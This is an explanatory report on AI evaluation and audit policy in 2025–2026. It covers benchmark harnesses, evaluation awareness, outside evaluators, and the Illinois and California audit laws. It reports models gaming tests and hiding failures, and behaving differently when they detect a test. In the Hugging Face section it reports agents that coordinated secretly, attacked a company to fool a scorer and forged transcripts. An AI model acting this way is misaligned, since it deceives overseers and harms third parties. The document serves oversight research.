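Even with fresh questions, a score depends on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 its operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two set-ups. The standard one is the same for every developer, and the model has to choose which notes to keep as it plays. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results on games outside its public set:

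| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best results, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from the same model on the same games. OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent figure when it launched Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared this figure with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had taken the test in the standard set-up, so much of the apparent leap came from the software around the model.

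OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the standard set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol lost its reasoning after every move and gradually lost access to its earlier moves. With two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize replies that a common set-up allows fair comparison between developers, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under that set-up. It now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

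An auditor has to decide what a test is meant to find out. To compare developers, the auditor should use the same set-up for all of them. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, the auditor should use the set-up in which the model performs best, because attackers will look for it too. In either case, the auditor should choose the set-up before seeing any results and publish the choice, so that a developer can't pick the more flattering score afterwards.

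The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

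| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer who wants the work done properly. But a model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied.

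### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that detects a test may also behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task. Neither new questions nor a fixed set-up can solve this problem. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness by asking models directly, reading their written reasoning and examining their internal activity.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell tests from real use. It gave 12 models 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, and its score for the record was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A model's overall result was how often it gave a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would achieve this half the time. Results ranged from 76 per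 cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

These rates depend on the method. A question that worked well with one model could be nearly useless with another, so Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model. Records of real use also looked more or less like tests depending on which model had produced them, which could change the ranking. The rates measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers this possibility during an actual test.

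The model's written reasoning offers more direct evidence of what it considers during a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a second AI model to grade how clearly this reasoning showed suspicion of a test, counting even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of its models, describe a growing problem. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rates of awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

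A model's internal activity can reveal awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of conversations in the main behavioural test. Of the turns in those tests, 6.5 per cent showed only unspoken awareness and 1.1 per cent contained spoken awareness, so reading only the model's words would have missed about six in seven of the clear cases. Another 9.4 per cent of turns were ambiguous, so the true rate of awareness could be considerably higher.

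A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic saw "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8 but called the trend worth watching. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

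Anthropic tried to measure the effect by suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of awareness of being tested and repeating its tests. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. The model may therefore be less safe in real use than its test results suggest. Anthropic suggests instead that the model may use its suspicion of a test to spot misuse, and would be just as suspicious of a real request. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right. The suppression also seems to have affected what the model said about tests more than its unspoken awareness, so the measured effect could be too small.

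A clean result then supports a weaker conclusion. When a model refuses all of 100 weapon requests, the 3 per cent bound on compliance assumes that it treated them as real. Suppose it recognised 60 of them as tests and would have refused those however it normally behaves. The auditor can then learn about real use only from the other 40, and the bound rises to about 7 per cent. This still assumes that the 40 are typical of real requests, but they may be the milder or more ordinary ones. If the auditor can't tell which requests the model recognised, they can't soundly calculate the bound.

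A bad result is harder to dismiss than a good one, because a model that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well. But a bad result isn't conclusive either, since Li and colleagues note that a model might misbehave because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A score can mislead if the test measures the wrong thing, even when the test is new, the set-up is suitable and the model doesn't know it is being tested. Social scientists call the match between a test and the quality it is meant to measure "construct validity". In 2025 more than forty researchers reviewed the construct validity of over 400 AI benchmarks, and four of them summarised the results in the article *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues). The vast majority of the benchmarks fell short of best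 practice in at least one of the five areas the team examined. About half of the benchmark papers did not clearly define what they meant to measure, and few used statistics to compare models.

Undefined terms are a particular problem for safety tests. If "harmlessness" means refusing harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets full marks. That score would not help a user who wanted harmless but useful answers.

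Many tests also measure several abilities at once. Bean and colleagues give the example of a model that knows the answers but appears not to, because it can't produce them in the required data format. On an ordinary benchmark, this error lowers the model's score, so the developer has a reason to find it. On a test of dangerous abilities, the same error makes the model look safer, and the developer has no commercial reason to complain. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately, which would expose the problem. They also recommend examining wrong answers individually, as OpenAI eventually did with SWE-bench Verified.

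### The measurement trap

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that better tests can only postpone these failures. Developers compete on benchmark results and use them to guide training, so the process that produces the models also makes the tests less reliable. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but a model can learn to perform for a test without anyone instructing it to. Gasser and colleagues call this a measurement trap and argue that any metric will inevitably decay under enough pressure. They see withheld question sets as necessary but not sufficient.

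A model can react to signs of a test within a conversation, but the test does not normally change its weights. For one test to improve the model's score on the next, the developer has to train on the results or use them to choose between versions. The claim that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way, without human intervention, is therefore overstated. An auditor can make such training and selection harder by withholding the questions and the detailed answers, and by testing only one version.

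Results on held-out questions are also evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that competition produces only skill at taking familiar tests. If that were true, every model should have done worse on GSM1k, but the strongest did about as well as before. Competition had evidently improved their arithmetic, though it had also inflated some weaker models' scores. The argument holds up better for held-out questions in a familiar format, which can miss narrow optimisation, as they did in the American school district whose pupils did well on new questions of the usual kind. A model can also recognise a question as a test without having seen it before.

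Test questions are also hard to keep secret. Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions to AI companies to test models that run only on those companies' servers. They trusted the companies not to train on the questions, but held a few back in case the rest leaked.

Incident data, meaning records of what models have done wrong in use, avoid some of these difficulties because there are no test questions to leak. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's reports of internal incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get round restrictions, including attempts to have another copy conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because it suggested the company would also notice something worse. But it warned that fewer incidents in a future model could be more concerning, as the model might have learned to avoid detection.

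A falling number of incidents is therefore as ambiguous as a rising test score, much like the falling reports of violence in American schools. Gasser and colleagues say that monitoring after release can become less reliable, as any other instrument can. The developer also controls most of the records. METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on the company's confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of METR's conclusions. Outsiders can report an incident that affects them, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but only after it has happened.

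Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation should expire unless someone shows that it still works. They also want several separate measures instead of a single score, and a body whose main job is to check the tests. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports an expiry date, since OpenAI abandoned it 18 months after publishing it and some of the benchmark's faults had been there from the start. Frequent replacement makes it harder to compare results across years, but examiners could limit this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for one cycle.

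Their preference for specifying procedures rather than fixed targets is harder to defend. They would have engineers, independent researchers and affected users regularly discuss who is being harmed and what would count as failure. These discussions could reveal problems that no metric covers. But auditors under the Digital Services Act had few fixed numbers to apply, and many fell back on the platforms' own benchmarks. Although developers can game numerical limits, auditors may struggle to show that a developer has failed without them.

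## Outside evaluation of frontier developers in 2025 and 2026

A few small organisations, mostly non-profits, carry out much of the outside testing of frontier models. METR and Apollo Research study whether AI systems could escape human control or work against their developers. Transluce investigates how models behave and whether developers' own tests capture that behaviour, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models, often before release. The private groups still negotiate access with each company separately.

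Terms for evaluators can differ even within one company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also has access comparable to an employee's.

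### What developers ask evaluators to do

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, sorts outside evaluations by purpose. An evaluator may confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or checking whether the results support a claim of safety. An evaluator may instead test whether the claim is robust by using its own methods and trying to break the model's safeguards. Some evaluators mainly provide the developer with expertise or extra staff, which is closer to contract work than to an audit.

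Rerunning tests is most useful when a result falls close to a threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve half the hacking tasks of a certain kind. Its new model solves 45 out of 100. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 55 per cent. The same success rate on 1,000 tasks would narrow the range to between 42 and 48 per cent, and the evaluator could say with some confidence that the model was below the threshold. A rerun can also expose scoring mistakes. But if the developer has trained the model on those tasks, a rerun will reproduce the inflated score, and the evaluator needs new tasks in a different format.

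According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers decide when to bring in an evaluator and how deep the assessment goes. The Forum also acknowledges that few organisations can do this work. These organisations have no shared technical standards, so their results are hard to compare.

### An evaluation of unreleased models, step by step

In November 2026 Apollo Research announced an evaluation at OpenAI that covers models still in development. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to training data, records of flagged behaviour and selected models, including some that OpenAI has not released. They want to know whether a model tries to subvert the methods that keep it or its successors under control, for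 example by secretly disabling a monitoring tool.

The team will examine whether training encourages subversion. For example, a model that scores higher in training by hiding a failed task may learn to hide things. The team will also check whether tests designed to provoke subversion do provoke it. Because the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test (evaluation awareness), the team will also look for subversion during its everyday use inside OpenAI.

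The remaining task is to test whether someone reading the model's reasoning would notice a plan to subvert its controls. If they wouldn't, the absence of suspicious reasoning in the tests and records would be weak evidence that the model had no such plan. Apollo plans to publish reports, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. The evaluation will run into 2027, so it can't yet show how OpenAI responds to a bad result.

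### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

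OpenAI was running the agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

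The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the task. But they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject answers obtained this way, so hundreds of them worked together to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up the check they expected, so their first method of cheating would probably have worked.

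The agents also tampered with the kind of evidence that auditors rely on. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7 per cent), an agent had made it look as if it ran a different command. The cases the investigators noticed were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. An auditor who reads an agent's logs therefore has to check that the agent couldn't alter them.

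### What OpenAI's terms left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced this behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. That last question became important in court after California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

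The inquiry was planned to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them broader data, which led them to revise the report substantially. For example, they learned only on the third visit that a label they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of one agent, so a two-day inquiry would have left that mistake in the report.

Even six days was short for the amount of evidence. Divided among three people, the 1,300 extremely long transcripts come to about 72 per person per day. The investigators therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the original experiments, and it missed some tampering they already knew about. They also could not run the internal model most involved in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

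OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of its scope and terms. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. OpenAI also limited the public version to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others in the public one.

METR took no payment for the inquiry, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But its staff worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this worry affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their admission suggests that even an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure to please a company whose permission it needs to return.

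METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Its own investigators could do neither with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

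### Four levels of assurance

The four assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues link an auditor's access to the conclusions that an audit can support:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information that the company provides | Conclusions mainly about one system | A starting point for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
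| 3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | More confidence across systems and practices, but not proof against serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | Ruling out deception that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible |

The higher levels matter because the company knows more than the auditor. At level 2, the auditor might compare the company's account with training records and interviews, but the company could still withhold a record that the auditor had no reason to think existed. METR's inquiry at OpenAI looks closest to level 1, since OpenAI set the limits and compiled most of the evidence. The employee-like access that Anthropic has given METR appears closer to level 2.

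Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, because risk depends on all three. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument because it began during an internal test and mainly involved an internal model. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have examined how the company isolated its test agents.

### The September pledges

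Two months after the attack, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers embed outside evaluators in their offices. Anthropic would give its evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would follow. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said evaluators would have "employee-like access".

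Later that month, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that both companies signed. It encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, points out that the pledges did not specify who would fund the evaluators, what access they would get and to whom they would report.

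In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are considerably stronger than those of the August inquiry at OpenAI.

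OpenAI announced its programme in November. Besides Apollo's evaluation, it includes two assessments by METR, which cover alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing its internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Much of Goodfire's work supplements the company's staff, in the Frontier Model Forum's terms.

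Critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

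In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. The two judgements are compatible because the accord calls only for a partnership with an outside evaluator and sets no minimum access.

### Whether insiders can stay independent

More access can also make evaluators less independent. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need access to people more than documents, since a million files can be as useless as none. But he fears that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for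 "cultural capture". Rotating evaluators between companies could reduce this risk.

Embedding evaluators may also affect how the models behave. Transluce found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI company, though the effects were small on average. An embedded evaluator who tests a model from a staff account may therefore see better behaviour than the public does. The evaluator could check for this by repeating some tests from ordinary accounts.

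### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who interviews staff needs them to speak openly, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made staff less willing to do so. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

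Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the company really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor how AI agents think. Balesni said he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

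OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, but gave no details. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

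The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who leaks secrets to an evaluator, but it could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish someone for being candid. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR is part of the November programme. Staff may still hesitate to speak to evaluators if they don't know which conversations could get them dismissed. Written rules on what staff may share would protect both them and the company's secrets.

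### Too few people and no settled source of money

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the developer's team role for role, which would take many more specialists than the existing groups have.

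Money is a further constraint. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services free of charge in its six-day inquiry. A small non-profit might have struggled to pay for them, so OpenAI's donation also determined how much evidence the investigators could process. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. Infobae reports that Anthropic also wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent. An evaluator that takes no fees needs other funding.

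Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay into a common pool to fund evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would weaken the link between an evaluator's income and its verdict, as it did for Gujarat's pollution auditors, but evaluators would still fear losing access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Evaluators would also need a right to return that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

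### Voluntary access or a legal duty

Voluntary access can be quick and generous. OpenAI agreed to METR's inquiry 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face and later gave the investigators more time and data than it had first offered. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. This can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

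*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), published by his organisation, the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change much. The group doesn't conclude that policymakers should do nothing. Its guidelines call for expertise ranging from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health, and say assessors should examine a company's internal incentives as well as its technology.

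More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to go further than the current pilots. They want each company to give several groups the same access as its own safety staff and to let evaluators keep full editorial control. They also want evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. If several groups had access, a company would gain less by favouring a lenient one.

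The main weakness of voluntary evaluation is that the company can withdraw or narrow it when it becomes inconvenient. Companies made the September pledges while the industry was under intense public scrutiny, and by November the two that had promised similar access offered quite different terms. Bauer-Kahan adds that companies may run tests for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy's warning is a good reason not to rely on a checklist, but a law could set minimum terms for access and publication and still leave companies free to offer more. It could also require an outside inquiry after any sufficiently serious incident, so that the company responsible could not decide whether to hold an inquiry or which questions it covered.

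## Audit laws for frontier AI: Illinois, California and the European Union

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US state law to require yearly outside audits of the largest frontier developers. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as building on earlier laws in California and New York. Those laws made developers disclose how they manage risk, but did not require anyone to check the disclosures. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with support from both parties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

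California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring any company to hire one. The European Union expects outside testing of the most capable models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break EU rules.

### Who must be audited in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an equally powerful model and less revenue doesn't need an audit but must publish basic facts about the model.

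The Act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The audit therefore does not cover emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, however many people it harms.

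From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover topics such as the security of model weights, the response to serious incidents and the risks of using models inside the company. The yearly audits also begin in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

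### What the Illinois auditor checks

Law firms disagree about how much of the Act the audit covers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with only the section on frameworks. The statute supports DLA Piper's reading, because it requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which is section 10.

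Besides the framework, section 10 requires companies to produce a transparency report for each new model and to give the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in section 15, and whistleblower protections are in section 20. The auditor would examine how a company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to describe this, but doesn't have to check whether the company reported them to the state on time.

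Section 17 lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment. Some of the drafters may therefore have had a wider audit in mind, but the clause only sets conditions for federal substitutes and doesn't add to the Illinois auditor's task.

Under section 10, the auditor mainly checks the company against rules that the company wrote itself. The Act requires developers to describe the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but doesn't set any. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards once a model can solve 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and another sets its threshold at 80 per cent. If both have a model that solves 60 per cent, only the first must add the safeguards, and both can pass the audit.

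A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a new model is about to cross a threshold, the developer can therefore raise the threshold. Doing so publicly may embarrass the developer, but the auditor would then apply the new threshold.

The audit can still reveal that a company has broken its own promises. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. An auditor could report, for example, that the person responsible for safety learned of a release only after it happened, which no outsider could discover by testing the model.

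### The Illinois auditor's independence and access

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

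These rules leave out several protections that other schemes have used. The state doesn't license or approve the auditor, and a company can keep the same one indefinitely. The Act sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with a company it has audited. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing services, like those OpenAI gave METR, would count as one.

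The company must give the auditor all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test a model. An auditor might argue that access to the model is reasonably necessary, but a company could reply that documents are enough to show whether it followed its framework.

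### What Illinois publishes and punishes

The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods and information they used. The lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a slow audit could delay publication for months.

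The state receives the redacted copy too. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, though the company must keep that report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit.

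A bad audit result carries no automatic penalty. But a developer that breaks its own framework, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The publicity may harm the largest developers more than the penalty.

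Illinois has made missing audits easier to spot than New York City did for hiring tools. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement before operating in Illinois, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders can use the list to identify companies that have not published an audit and ask them why.

### California's rules for auditors

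California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework much like the one in Illinois, but it does not require audits. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. According to the bill text provided by the law firm Sidley, the law keeps these reports, and assessments of the risks from internal use, out of public records. Violations can carry penalties of up to $1 million.

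In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires a company to hire one. The industry can therefore still assess itself, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said that California can't expect it to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

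The first law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organisation can charge the companies it assesses, but its fees must be at market rates and can't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, incompetence or poor cybersecurity. A company sued over harm from its AI system can cite an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which gives it some reason to pay for one.

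From 2029, the second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of companies' compliance with California's AI laws to register first. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registered auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also can't assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

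Lawmakers weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the successive versions. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired by the company afterwards can therefore still gain by being lenient.

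Nine days after signing the laws, the Governor of California issued *Executive Order N-9-26*, which told the agency to finish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 instead of January 2028, and to bring forward work on the register to December 2027. The order also asked for advice by mid-November on whether to place verifiers permanently inside frontier developers, have them check the developers' safety frameworks, and require a tested "kill switch" for frontier models.

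### What California may require next

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. Its four outside advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and that independent bodies test and verify models during training, development and use. This would remove the main limitation of the Illinois audit, which a company can pass by following a weak framework of its own.

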